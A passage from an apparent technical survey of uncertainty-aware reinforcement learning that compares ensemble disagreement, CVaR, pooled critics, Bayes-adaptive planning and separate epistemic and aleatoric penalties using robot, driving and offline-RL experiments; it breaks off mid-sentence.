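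The last score follows almost by definition, since a collision in this arena means that the distance to an obstacle has become too small. The collision predictor is a more informative comparison, although it requires data from many past collisions.

The evidence that disagreement made the robot less safe is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. If the two sets of 200 runs were independent, a gap as large as that between 34 percent with disagreement and 26 percent with no risk signal would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. The runs share their starting conditions, which may make this comparison more precise, but Wang reports a significance test only for disagreement against the collision predictor. That gap, 34 against 14 percent, is far too large to be chance.

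Wang's explanation rests on where the models disagree. Over about 50,000 visited states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11 overall, with 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. A moving obstacle's path is easy to predict once the robot has seen it, so the models agree about the path even as the obstacle approaches. The models disagree more in open areas where data are thin. A penalty on disagreement can therefore push the robot out of open space and into narrow gaps that the models predict well.

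Wang limits the claim to tasks where the robot sees only part of the situation and harm begins at a sharp boundary. Wang writes that disagreement penalties behave more sensibly when the agent observes everything and the dynamics are smooth. The experiments on risk signals used lidar, not camera images. An ensemble of three is also small. A larger ensemble might give a steadier signal, but it would not help near moving obstacles if all its members predict them well.

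### What the collision result refutes

When disagreement is the only risk signal, the planner's cost has no term for collisions, so a plan that passes through an obstacle scores well if its predicted endpoint is close to the goal. The other three signals all give the planner some information about collisions, so the experiment compares a planner that has this information with one that lacks it.

Yu and colleagues' guarantee applies to the return, so it does not guarantee that a penalty will account for dangers the reward omits. In Wang's task, the objective measures distance to the goal. A perfect penalty would keep the robot from overestimating how close it will get, but the robot could still hit every obstacle on the way. CVaR would also miss collisions, because the worst tenth of outcomes would be the runs that end farthest from the goal, whether or not the robot hit anything.

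The two settings also differ in how much the agent can exploit the model's errors. A policy trained inside a model can exploit them over many updates, whereas Wang's planner compares 50 short plans and then observes the environment again. A penalty on the model's errors helps less when the agent hardly exploits them.

The result is therefore evidence against the fairly common practice of using disagreement to measure harm, but not against using it to keep a policy where its model is accurate. Wang proposes that before deployment, designers compare a candidate signal with recorded outcomes and reject it if the correlation is below 0.3 or the AUC is below 0.65. Disagreement would miss both thresholds here. Because the check requires recorded accidents, it can't validate a signal for a catastrophe that has never happened.

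### Adding disagreement to a failure predictor

A better test of the penalty's original purpose would give the agent a measure of harm and then check whether disagreement adds anything. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) ran such a comparison in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. A safety filter checked each action and replaced it with a safer one if the world model predicted trouble.

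The filter can detect danger in two ways. A classifier trained on labelled failures detects known kinds of failure, such as a falling block. An ensemble flags a prediction as unfamiliar if its members disagree by more than a threshold, which the researchers set using recordings held back from training. The table gives the results over 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Failed (%) | Ran out of time (%) | Actions replaced (%) |
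|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Known failures only | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Unfamiliarity only | 28 | 1 | 14 |
| Both | 20 | 8 | 38 |

Adding disagreement to the failure classifier lowered the failure rate from 30 to 20 percent. The filter that used unfamiliarity alone learned only from successful runs, so it also differs from the others in its training data. The combined filter also interfered far more often. Its success rate was 72 percent, almost the same as the unfamiliarity filter's 71 percent, because it turned some failures into unfinished attempts. That is worthwhile if a failure breaks something, but not if the task can simply be retried.

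Seo and colleagues also tried measuring unfamiliarity by the largest predicted noise, the quantity MOPO uses in its penalty. This version, which kept the failure classifier, failed in 25 percent of runs and ran out of time in 11 percent. Both rates were higher than those of the version based on disagreement.

Their filter has no special protection against chance. They acknowledge that it uses the expected safety violation and that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations. A follow-up paper, *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026), deals with random outcomes. One of its examples is a car whose steering sometimes turns the wrong way. Turning right beside an obstacle is safe if the steering works but ends in a crash if it doesn't, while driving straight is safe either way.

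The new filter rates an action by the worst next state that is plausible under the world model, so it accounts for bad random outcomes even in familiar situations. It excludes states unlike anything in the training data, because otherwise the search for a worst case could return an impossible event and make every action look unsafe. On a real robot arm, the method cut the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent.

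Unfamiliar situations also cause false alarms. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, note that a pure novelty detector responds to any new situation, including ones the robot can handle. Their system raises an alarm only if the robot's observations have been unfamiliar for some time and its planned actions are highly uncertain. It learns what is normal from successful runs, so it needs no examples of failure.

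Requiring both signs reduces false alarms but misses dangers that show only one. Seo and colleagues' filter treats either sign as a reason to intervene, which helps explain why it replaced so many actions. A robot that confidently repeats a familiar motion with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster shows neither sign, so both rules miss it.

### A robot hand that learns when people step in

In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (September 2026), Yin, Zhang and colleagues trained a robot hand with 16 joints to pick up objects and open drawers. Their system predicts harm and model uncertainty separately, and also learns from human judgement. An operator watched the training and pressed a pedal to take control if the hand had lost its grip or was about to leave its workspace. Earlier systems used such takeovers mainly as corrections, but here the world model also learns to predict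 them.

From the current state and a proposed action, the model predicts the next state, the reward, the probability that the attempt will end and the probability that the operator will take over. The part that predicts the next state is an ensemble of five networks, whose spread gives a separate estimate of ignorance. The policy learns from a score that combines these outputs:

score = predicted reward − 1.0 × P(attempt ends) − 0.4 × P(takeover) − 1.0 × disagreement

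People usually step in before an object falls, so the takeover term gives an earlier warning than the prediction that the attempt will end. It also covers a kind of harm that the reward leaves out, since the reward records only task success. Yin and colleagues keep the takeover prediction out of the network that estimates future returns. Otherwise, the system would treat the operator's habits as part of the task.

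In tests without human help, the hand succeeded in 85 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the task, compared with 60 to 83 percent for the same method without a world model. Near the end of training on the drawer task, the operator's share of control was 1.8 percent with the world model and 11.3 percent without it.

The comparison removes the whole world model, so these success rates do not show how much the takeover prediction contributes. In a separate test on two tasks, Yin and colleagues set only the takeover weight to zero, and the hand needed longer before it could work without interventions. This suggests that the prediction itself helps. Each result comes from one training run with one operator, who knew which method was running. A more cautious or more relaxed operator would take over in different situations, which would change the situations the hand is trained to avoid.

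Predicting harm separately does not by itself solve the problem of rare catastrophes, because the score weights each probability in direct proportion to its size. A takeover probability of one half lowers the score by 0.2, but a one-in-a-thousand chance that the attempt ends in disaster lowers it by only 0.001. Even if the predictor identifies the danger exactly, the policy will still accept it for a slightly higher reward. Wang's collision predictor also enters the planner's cost proportionally.

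Disagreement also acts as a gate on the score: the more the five networks disagree, the less weight the score has in training. The weight is one half at a disagreement of 0.03 and about 12 percent at 0.05. The gate multiplies the whole score, so it weakens the warnings about failure and takeover along with the predicted reward. This protects the policy from unreliable predictions, but it also gives the warnings the least weight in the states where the model's predictions are most uncertain.

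### Errors that every model shares

Disagreement among the models in an ensemble is an imperfect guide to error, because they can all make the same mistake. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports how well disagreement among five models ranked their prediction errors. The correlation was 0.678 in situations like those in normal use. Under random actions, which lead away from the training data, it was 0.027, too small to show any relationship.

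The size of the disagreement can also be misleading. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested a released robot world model whose ensemble members share part of one network, like those in the robot model of Li and colleagues. Replacing these members with independently trained models roughly halved the overconfidence, but the independent models were still overconfident by a factor of about 5 when predicting 100 steps ahead. The range that should have contained the true outcome 68 percent of the time contained it only 15 percent of the time.

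A harm predictor trained on real accidents can catch some errors that the ensemble misses, because it doesn't learn from the model's own predictions. But it can't catch them if both depend on an input that omits the danger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that two situations may be identical for predicting reward but differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. A model trained only to predict reward may discard that fact, which makes it unavailable to any predictor that relies on the model's summary of the situation.

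### Five dangers and four approaches

The harm predictor in the table is a network trained on recorded accidents or interventions. It lowers the score in proportion to the probability it predicts. Both CVaR columns apply to harm that lowers the return, except in the row about harm absent from the reward.

| Danger | Disagreement penalty | CVaR on estimated odds | CVaR with a credal set | Harm predictor |
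|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar state | Avoids it if the models disagree there | Misses it if the estimates look good | Avoids it while data are scarce | Unreliable far from its training examples |
| Familiar random catastrophe | Misses it | Avoids it unless ordinary gains outweigh it in the tail | Avoids it unless ordinary gains outweigh it in the tail | Locates it, but gives a rare event little weight |
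| Catastrophe not yet recorded | Avoids it only if the models disagree there | Misses it | Avoids it while data are scarce, if the list of outcomes includes it | Usually misses it, for lack of examples |
| Harm absent from the reward | Misses it, except by coincidence | Misses it | Misses it | Locates it if people have labelled it |
| Error shared by all models | Misses it | Covers only limited errors in nonzero probabilities | Covers it only if the plausible range includes the truth | May catch it if its inputs show the danger |

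## Applying one risk measure to both uncertainties

An agent can also guard against ignorance and chance with a single calculation. It picks a random member of an ensemble, draws an outcome from that member's prediction, and repeats this many times. The pooled outcomes spread widely if the members disagree or if every member predicts a variable outcome, so CVaR applied to the pool responds to both uncertainties. As data accumulate, the members' predictions converge, but the pool keeps the randomness they all predict, so CVaR still reflects a known random danger.

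A designer who uses this approach needs no separate uncertainty penalty. The drawback is that one number, α, sets the agent's caution towards two quite different problems.

### How 1R2R builds pessimistic experience

Rigter and colleagues designed 1R2R, short for "one risk to rule them all", for offline learning. It works in six steps:

1. Train seven networks on the dataset and keep the five that best predict 1,000 held-out transitions. Each network predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward.
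2. Start an imagined run from a recorded state and let the current policy choose an action.
3. Draw ten candidate next states from the pooled predictions of the five networks.
4. Rank the candidates by the critic's estimate of their value and discard the best ones. At α = 0.5, the worst five remain.
5. Pick one of the remaining candidates at random, add the transition to a synthetic dataset, and continue from there. An imagined run lasts one step or five, depending on the task.
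6. Update the critic and the policy on batches drawn half from the real data and half from the synthetic data.

The critic only has to learn an ordinary average, because the samples are already selected for bad outcomes. This selection happens at every step, so the policy optimises dynamic CVaR.

Rigter and colleagues illustrate the effect with a single decision whose payoff equals the next state. An agent that maximised its average payoff in the learned models chose an action of 1, which lay outside the data. Among the recorded actions, 0.4 had the best average payoff, but its outcomes varied widely. An action of −0.35, which lay within the data and had steadier outcomes, ranked above both under CVaR at α = 0.1.

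### How the two uncertainties combine

A simple case shows how much each uncertainty contributes. Suppose that every member predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_A, and that the members' means follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_E. Suppose also that the value of the next state changes by K for each unit of change in the state. By the law of total variance, the pooled next state has variance σ_E² + σ_A², and its value has

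CVaR_α = V(μ₀) − c_α |K| √(σ_E² + σ_A²)

Here V(μ₀) is the value at the average prediction. The factor c_α equals exp(−z²/2) / (α√(2π)), where z is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution. At α = 0.1, c_α is about 1.755. The table gives the amount deducted at this α when K is 1.

| Disagreement σ_E | No randomness (σ_A = 0) | σ_A = 1 | σ_A = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.55 | 17.64 | 17.90 |
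| 3 | 5.27 | 5.55 | 6.33 |
| 1 | 1.755 | 2.48 | 3.92 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.755 | 3.51 |

For an action with σ_A = 1, the deduction falls from 5.55 to 1.755 as data reduce σ_E from 3 to 0. A penalty on disagreement alone would fall to zero.

The square root also means that the smaller uncertainty has little effect on the deduction when the other is much larger. When the models agree, raising the randomness σ_A from 1 to 2 adds 1.755 to the deduction. When their disagreement σ_E is 10, the same change adds only 0.26, so an agent choosing between two unfamiliar actions has little reason to prefer the less random one. Likewise, when σ_A is 10, a disagreement of 1 adds only 0.09, so the agent will hardly distinguish a noisy action it knows well from one it knows less well.

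### What each part of 1R2R contributes

Rigter and colleagues removed one part of the algorithm at a time. One reduced version draws from the ensemble without discarding the good outcomes, which makes it ordinary model-based learning. The other still discards the good outcomes but uses a single model, so it cannot detect disagreement between models.

They also ran their earlier algorithm RAMBO, which trains its world model to produce pessimistic outcomes for actions outside the data. RAMBO guards against errors in the model but maximises the average return within it. Rigter points out in his thesis that maximising the average suits a policy that will run many times, because good and bad luck then average out.

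Two tasks involve real randomness. The first is the earlier currency task, in which an agent must sell 100 units before a deadline. In the second, an agent sets the doses of two HIV drugs for a simulated patient every 20 days for 1,000 days, and the drugs' effectiveness varies at random. Scores are scaled so that 0 is a random policy's score and 100 is an expert's average.

| Method | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, average |
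|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| MOPO | 55.0 | 64.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The danger in the currency task comes from movements in the exchange rate rather than a lack of data, so the task clearly separates the two kinds of caution. RAMBO has an excellent average but does poorly in its worst tenth of outcomes, as does 1R2R without its risk aversion. Both tend to wait for a better rate, which usually works. Removing the ensemble from 1R2R made little difference, and with five training runs per version, the gap between 64.0 and 61.3 could be chance.

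In the published settings, the starting rate averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score of 100 corresponds to 135 units of the new currency. These settings imply that an agent that converted everything in the first step would average 74.1 and score 67.6 on the worst tenth. CODAC, a risk-sensitive method without a world model, scored 74.0 and 67.6, so it had probably learned this strategy. 1R2R earned more on average, but it scored 64.0 on the worst tenth, the measure it was meant to improve, which is slightly worse than the trivial strategy.

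The HIV results are weaker evidence for pooling. RAMBO, which does not account for chance, nearly matched 1R2R on the worst tenth. Both reduced versions of 1R2R scored lower, but their worst-tenth scores varied greatly between training runs, with standard deviations of 21.9 without risk aversion and 12.4 with a single model. Rigter and colleagues report that some of these runs became unstable, so part of the drop came from failed training rather than greater risk-taking.

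Rigter and colleagues also tested 1R2R on 12 datasets from simulated robots whose movements involve no randomness, so any risk must come from ignorance. On hopping and walking data recorded under random policies, removing either the risk aversion or the ensemble made the critic's estimates diverge in at least one run. Removing risk aversion lowered the score from 92.9 to 55.3 on a hopping dataset of mixed quality, but raised it from 81.6 to 88.6 on another that included expert runs. Risk aversion can therefore serve as an uncertainty penalty, but it isn't necessary on every dataset.

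### Where simpler methods won

In further tests, random forces pushed the hopping and walking robots, which could fall over. Rigter and colleagues scored each method on its worst tenth of runs. With data from a policy's whole training history, 1R2R was the best or nearly the best. For the hopping robot under moderate forces, it scored 43.9, against 35.1 for RAMBO.

When the data mixed mediocre and expert runs, simpler methods usually scored higher than 1R2R. For the walking robot under strong forces, 1R2R scored 10.8, while TD3+BC, which stays close to the recorded actions, scored 60.2. CQL, which lowers the estimated return of actions outside the data, scored 55.5. Neither TD3+BC nor CQL models risk. Under moderate forces, CQL scored 72.3 and 1R2R scored 34.8. In tasks like this, avoiding a fall can depend more on copying a competent policy than on estimating the tail of a distribution.

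Rigter and colleagues link these losses to a known weakness of model-based methods on data from several different policies. They also acknowledge that their normal distributions cannot represent outcomes whose distribution has more than one peak. Adding computation, by using 15 networks instead of 5 or 50 candidate states instead of 10, mostly left the walking robot's scores similar or lower.

Training only on synthetic data hurt performance far more, cutting the worst-tenth score on one walking dataset from 46.0 to 1.8. The real transitions in each batch evidently help keep the policy near its data, which qualifies the claim by Rigter and colleagues that risk aversion alone is enough.

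### Mild settings and rare events

In all these tests, Rigter and colleagues chose α from 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for each dataset, along with the length of the imagined runs, by trying policies in the true environment. The selection repeats at every step, so the effect of even these mild-looking levels compounds. At α = 0.5, a sequence of five unlucky transitions can become 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as it really is.

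A catastrophe that takes only one unlucky transition gets much less extra weight. At α = 0.5, its probability at most doubles. An agent that knew the exact odds of the one-in-a-thousand gamble would compute a CVaR of 2.99 at α = 0.5 and 3.88 at α = 0.9, and would accept the gamble at both levels. The real data give bad outcomes no extra weight, so in a batch that is half real and half synthetic, a bad outcome that should appear twice as often as in reality appears only about one and a half times as often.

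With the normal distributions in 1R2R, the agent would instead decline the gamble, but for the wrong reason. A normal distribution with the gamble's mean and standard deviation has a CVaR of about −2.2 at α = 0.9, so the agent would refuse it just as it would refuse the free lottery ticket.

Seo and Bajcsy later tested closely related sampling rules in learned world models. One rule scored each action by the worst of ten sampled next states. Another used the CVaR of a distributional critic trained on sampled states. Their own method searches directly for the worst next state that is still plausible. When random sideways pushes disturbed a simulated car, it failed in 3.4 percent of runs with a filter based on the worst of ten, 10.1 percent with one based on CVaR at α = 0.1, and 2.1 percent with one based on the direct search.

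The differences were larger when a robot arm had to use camera images to slide one block onto another. Without a filter, one policy failed in 54 percent of runs. The worst of ten reduced this to 50 percent, CVaR to 48 percent, and the direct search to 19 percent. For another policy, CVaR reduced failures from 42 to 19 percent, but it also reduced successes from 55 to 13 percent.

Seo and Bajcsy explain that when there are many possible next states, a few samples often miss the bad outcome, and that the extreme tail of a learned model can also contain impossible outcomes. They tested safety filters rather than 1R2R, but the third step of 1R2R relies on the same kind of sampling. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) compared risk-sensitive offline learning methods, but only those without a world model, so it did not retest 1R2R.

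### Pooling critics instead of world models

An agent can also pool predictions of the whole return. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) does this for a car that learns to drive fast off-road and can roll over while learning. Each of several critics predicts the probability of every return bin and learns from its own earlier predictions. Their predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and to differ elsewhere. The policy maximises the CVaR of the critics' pooled distribution, at a level that corresponds to α = 0.1.

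Stachowicz and Levine proved that the CVaR of the pool is never above the average of the critics' separate CVaRs. This follows from the optimisation form of CVaR, in which CVaR is the highest score that any target η can achieve. The pool's CVaR uses one target for all the critics, whereas the separate CVaRs use the best target for each critic, so their average is at least as high.

Suppose one of five critics predicts a 50 percent chance of a return of −100 and otherwise 0, while the other four predict 0 with certainty. Pooling their predictions gives a 10 percent chance of −100, so at α = 0.1 the pool's CVaR is −100, while its mean is −10. Averaging the critics' separate CVaRs, one of −100 and four of 0, gives −20. Stachowicz and Levine show a similar moment from a simulated rollover, when only one critic predicted the danger. The mean return stayed high while the CVaR dropped sharply.

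Pooling does not always make the estimate more cautious when critics disagree. In an example from Stachowicz and Levine, with its numbers rescaled here, one critic predicts returns of 10 or 5 with equal probability and another predicts 10 or −5. At α = 0.5 their CVaRs are 5 and −5, which average 0, and the pool's CVaR is also 0. They found such cases atypical. Across randomly generated mixtures of normal distributions, the extra deduction from pooling closely tracked the distance between the critics' tails.

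Rare catastrophes, however, are one of the exceptions. If every critic gives a loss a probability below α, they all have the same best target, and the pooled CVaR equals the average of their individual CVaRs. The pooled CVaR then depends only on the average estimated probability of the loss, not on how much the critics disagree about it.

Other researchers combine the members of an ensemble differently. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) averages the critics' CVaRs and separately measures how much the critics disagree. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) rejects predictions on which the members disagree too much, then requires the worst member's CVaR to stay within a safety limit. The table applies the three rules to the same predictions at α = 0.1.

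| Predictions | Average of the CVaRs | CVaR of the pool | Worst member's CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five critics gives −100 a 50% chance | −20 | −100 | −100 |
| One of five critics gives −100 a 10% chance | −20 | −20 | −100 |
| Two models of the gamble, with loss rates of 0 and 2 in 1,000 | −5.05 | −5.05 | −15.1 |

Only the worst-member rule is sensitive to the disagreement in the last two rows. It also makes the agent depend on its most pessimistic member, which may be wrong. None of the three rules helps if every member gives the catastrophe zero probability.

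### Fewer rollovers during training

RACER also trains the critics to give more uncertain estimates for actions beyond the current limits, and it starts with a low speed limit that it raises only as far as the CVaR estimate supports. The table gives the average number of rollovers in 250,000 steps of simulated training and the speed of the final policy in metres per second. The standard method is soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that does not account for the risk of bad outcomes.

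| Method | Rollovers, flat ground | Speed, flat ground | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Speed, bumpy ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| RACER without epistemic handling | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without adaptive limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |

On flat ground, the version without epistemic handling achieved about three quarters of the total reduction in rollovers. Adding that handling cut the remaining rollovers from 122 to 69. The version without it appears to drop the extra training of the critics as well as the ensemble, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. The full method was also faster than the standard one in these tests. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that fewer crashes leave the critics with fewer extreme events to fit. However, speed fell sharply once α was 0.05 or less.

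They also ran an earlier method that computes CVaR from a single normal distribution. It had 253 rollovers on flat ground and 445 on bumpy ground, and its training was unstable.

The test on a physical one-tenth-scale car was small, and the simulations are much stronger evidence. RACER failed twice during training and the standard method four times. Two of the standard method's failures happened at more than 2 metres per second, and none of RACER's did. RACER's final lap time was 5.2 seconds, compared with 5.9 for the standard method. If the two methods were equally likely to fail, RACER would still have two or fewer of the six failures about a third of the time.

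Those simulations measure accidents during learning, when the agent's ignorance matters most. They do not test a rollover that happens at random with well-known odds. Once the critics agree on those odds, the pool's CVaR is the CVaR of the return, and ordinary gains can still dilute a loss rarer than α.

### Learning during the run

In a simulated run, 1R2R samples afresh from the whole ensemble at every step, so it treats ignorance as new noise each time. But ignorance persists between steps. For example, a road that is busier than the agent expected is probably still busy ten minutes later. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) accounts for this by adding a belief to the state. The belief is a probability distribution over possible environments, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule after each transition. When planning, the agent takes into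 account what it will learn along the way.

In their example, an automated taxi starts the day without knowing the traffic conditions, but it can learn which roads are busy. Traffic lights and pedestrian crossings still cause random delays. A very late arrival may result from heavy traffic combined with a series of red lights, so the taxi needs to consider both.

The agent maximises the static CVaR of its total return, which depends on which environment it is in and on what happens there. In the dual form, an adversary can increase probabilities by a factor of at most 1/α, and this limit applies to the environment and the events within it combined. At α = 0.1, if the adversary makes a bad environment five times as likely, it can at most double the probability of an unlucky sequence within it. Once the agent knows its environment, the adversary can apply the full factor of 1/α to the random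 events there, so the agent remains cautious about a known random danger even after learning is complete.

A betting game shows why persistent ignorance matters. The agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 units in each of six rounds. It estimates a 10/11 probability of winning the first bet, but has very little evidence, so one loss raises its estimated probability of losing the next bet to 55 percent. Before the first bet, it puts the probability of six straight losses at about 1.9 percent. A planner that treats the 10/11 probability as known puts it at less than one in a million.

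The table compares three planners over 2,000 games. The first two optimised the level of α shown.

| Planner | α = 0.03: worst 3% | α = 0.03: average | α = 0.2: worst 20% | α = 0.2: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR with a belief that changes | 9.98 | 10.00 | 20.09 | 46.84 |
| CVaR with the average odds taken as certain | 0.00 | 15.72 | 19.33 | 39.86 |
| Highest average, with a belief that changes | 0.00 | 59.36 | 17.07 | 59.36 |

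At α = 0.03, the belief-based planner hardly bet and kept its 10 units, while the planner that took the odds as certain ended with nothing in its worst 3 percent of games. At α = 0.2, the belief-based planner also lost everything in its worst 3 percent of games, because wins elsewhere in the worst 20 percent could offset those losses.

In a second test, a car crossed a road network without knowing how long each type of road would take. At α = 0.2, planning with the changing belief gave a worst-fifth return of 27.8, while treating average travel times as certain gave 20.4.

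The belief also depends on the prior, the agent's opinion before it has any data. If the agent starts the one-in-a-thousand gamble with the prior from the betting game, then after ten wins it still gives a loss a probability of 0.8 percent, and at α = 0.1 it declines. After 182 straight wins, which have an 83 percent chance of happening, it considers a loss unlikely enough to accept. With this prior, the agent takes an unseen catastrophe into account for longer than it would with an ensemble of frequency counts, but not indefinitely.

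### An error in the search for the best policy

Rigter and colleagues treat planning as a game between the agent and the adversary, and use Monte Carlo tree search to find a policy. In the betting game at α = 0.03, this took about 18 seconds per game, while a method that works backwards through every state took more than two hours. The search must recompute the belief at each node, which rules out complicated priors. The number of possible histories also grows exponentially with the length of a run.

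The game adapts the risk-level method of Chow and colleagues, so it too can overstate a policy's CVaR. Hau and colleagues say their counterexample refutes the optimality claims of the 2021 paper, among others. They also note that the paper extended the method to uncertain environments without proof. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level instead of one policy for all levels.

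The criticism concerns the search for the best policy. Hau and colleagues confirm that the decomposition correctly evaluates a fixed policy, so the account of how chance and ignorance share one budget still holds. The scores in the table are also still valid, because they come from games the policies played. But the claim that the search came close to the optimum is less well supported, because the slower method used for comparison relies on the same flawed equation.

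### One setting for two problems

All three algorithms give the designer a single α, which is a problem when the agent estimates one uncertainty worse than the other. Suppose an action has σ_A = 1 and the true uncertainty about its mean is 5, but an overconfident ensemble has a disagreement of only 1. At α = 0.1 the deduction is 2.48, when it should be about 8.95. To correct this by changing only α, the designer would have to lower α below one in a billion, which would raise the deduction for a well-studied action with the same randomness from 1.755 to about 6.3.

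Rigter and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose risk measures that adjust the aversion to each uncertainty independently. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (September 2026) describes a driving system that partly does this. The system trains an ensemble of critics and chooses actions by CVaR, but it measures the critics' disagreement separately from the spread of returns they predict.

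## Giving each uncertainty its own setting

A designer may want to set an agent's caution towards lack of knowledge separately from its caution towards randomness, because more data can reduce only the first. For example, a delivery robot's operator might have an unfamiliar bridge inspected before the robot uses it, but send the robot by a longer road if the danger is gusts of wind whose odds are already well known.

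Separate settings would also correct for the overconfident ensemble, whose members disagreed by 1 when the true uncertainty was 5. Multiplying the disagreement by five corrects the deduction for the unfamiliar action and leaves the deduction for a well-studied action unchanged. But the designer has to know how overconfident the ensemble is.

### Separate weights on the two spreads

Depeweg and colleagues used their split of the uncertainty to train cautious policies. Their agent minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward, and its objective is

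average total cost + Σₜ √(λ_E² σ_E,t² + λ_A² σ_A,t²)

Here σ_E,t and σ_A,t are the epistemic and aleatoric standard deviations of the cost at step t, and the designer chooses the weights λ_E and λ_A. To estimate the standard deviations, the agent draws several networks from its distribution over possible models and simulates many runs with each. It keeps the same network for a whole run, so its uncertainty about the model persists from step to step. It then uses the law of total variance to split the variance of the cost at each step into σ_E,t² and σ_A,t².

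If the real system behaves like one of the networks, σ_E,t² is also the expected squared difference between the predicted average cost and the real average cost. A high λ_E therefore keeps the policy where the model's predictions are accurate, while a high λ_A keeps it where costs are steady.

Depeweg and colleagues tested the objective on a simulator modelled on industrial control systems and on a simulated wind turbine, using fixed data from an existing controller. On the industrial task, a policy trained with both weights set to zero had a higher real cost than its model predicted, and the gap opened after about 20 steps. With λ_E at 4 and λ_A at 0, the predicted and real costs were similar, and the real cost was lower than with both weights at zero.

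The best λ_A was 0 on the industrial task, where any aversion to noise made the results worse, and 7.5 on the wind turbine. Depeweg and colleagues attribute the turbine's higher value to the strong effect of turbulence on the average cost in noisy states. Equal weights, which amount to a single setting, gave a worse trade-off between cost and prediction error on both systems.

These tests measured average costs, so they don't show how well λ_A protects against a rare catastrophe. λ_A also penalises harmless variation, so a large enough value would make an agent refuse the free lottery ticket. When one uncertainty is large, the square root makes a small one add little to the penalty, as it does when an agent pools predictions. A designer who wants both to count in full can add λ_E σ_E,t and λ_A σ_A,t without the square root.

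### A cautious objective with a restraint on actions

Some offline methods handle each uncertainty with a different tool. ORAAC, the algorithm in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), has a critic that learns the distribution of returns and an imitation model that learns which actions the recorded policy tends to take. The imitation model proposes an action like those in the data, and another network adjusts it to improve a risk measure such as CVaR. The imitation model itself is not risk-averse.

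CODAC, from *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021), extends CQL, which lowers the estimated return of actions outside the data. CODAC lowers the whole predicted return distribution for those actions instead of only its mean, so their estimated CVaR is also conservative.

In both methods the designer can change the level of CVaR without changing the restraint. But an imitation model's output depends on how often the recorded policy chose an action, not on how well the agent can predict the action's outcomes. Suppose the policy took an action once in 1,000 steps, and the dataset holds ten million steps from similar states. The agent has about 10,000 examples of the action, enough to estimate most of its effects well, but the imitation model will still rarely generate it.

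Restraining the whole return distribution does not help an agent that ignores the tail. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) tested CODAC's penalty in a job-scheduling agent that chooses actions by their mean return. At the best penalty strength tested, the average performance gap was 1.59 percent larger than with a penalty on the mean, and the strongest penalty made training unstable.

### Two penalties that depend on each other

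*RE-SAC* (Zhang and Zheng, 2026) combines two penalties to control a simulated bus line with 22 stops, where passenger arrivals and traffic speeds vary at random. A late bus has more passengers to pick up, which delays it further until the bus behind catches up. To keep the buses evenly spaced, the agent decides how long to hold each one at a stop.

Against ignorance, RE-SAC trains an ensemble of critics, ten by default, and penalises their disagreement. Against chance, it adds a charge for large network weights to each critic's training loss. Smaller weights make the critic smoother, so its estimate changes less when the next state varies. If V is the critic's value, L is the fastest rate at which V changes, and the real distribution of next states lies within a distance δ of the estimated one, then

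lowest possible average of V ≥ estimated average of V − δL

Zhang and Zheng removed each penalty in turn and found that neither helped on its own. The full method reached a total reward of about −0.4 million. With only the penalty on weights, it reached about −0.55 million, the same as soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm that RE-SAC extends. With only the disagreement penalty, the reward collapsed during training to about −1.2 million, and the value estimates fell below −3,000.

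They conclude that the disagreement penalty was treating noise as missing data. This can happen because the standard error of a mean grows with the noise in the outcome. If two states have the same number of observations but one is ten times noisier, the critics' disagreement about its mean should be about ten times larger. That disagreement reflects real ignorance and fades with more data, but while the agent is learning, penalizing it partly penalizes noise. Giving each uncertainty its own setting therefore doesn't let a designer control them completely independently.

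The weight penalty is also a poor substitute for CVaR. During each update it is one fixed number for the whole critic, so it doesn't directly favour an action with a better tail. A very smooth critic could blur the boundary between a safe state and a fatal one. The experiment shows that the penalty stabilised learning in a noisy environment, which is useful, but not that it protects against a known random catastrophe.

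Zhang and Zheng also report that RE-SAC's value estimates were much more accurate than the standard algorithm's in the rarest states, and that its average error across all states was 1,647, against 4,343 for the standard algorithm. For each state, however, they counted only the critic in the ensemble that came closest to the true return. An agent can't know which critic that is, and this measure favours any method with many critics.

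### One risk measure inside another

Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *SENTINEL*, apply one risk measure within each model and another across the models. With CVaR for both, the value of an action is

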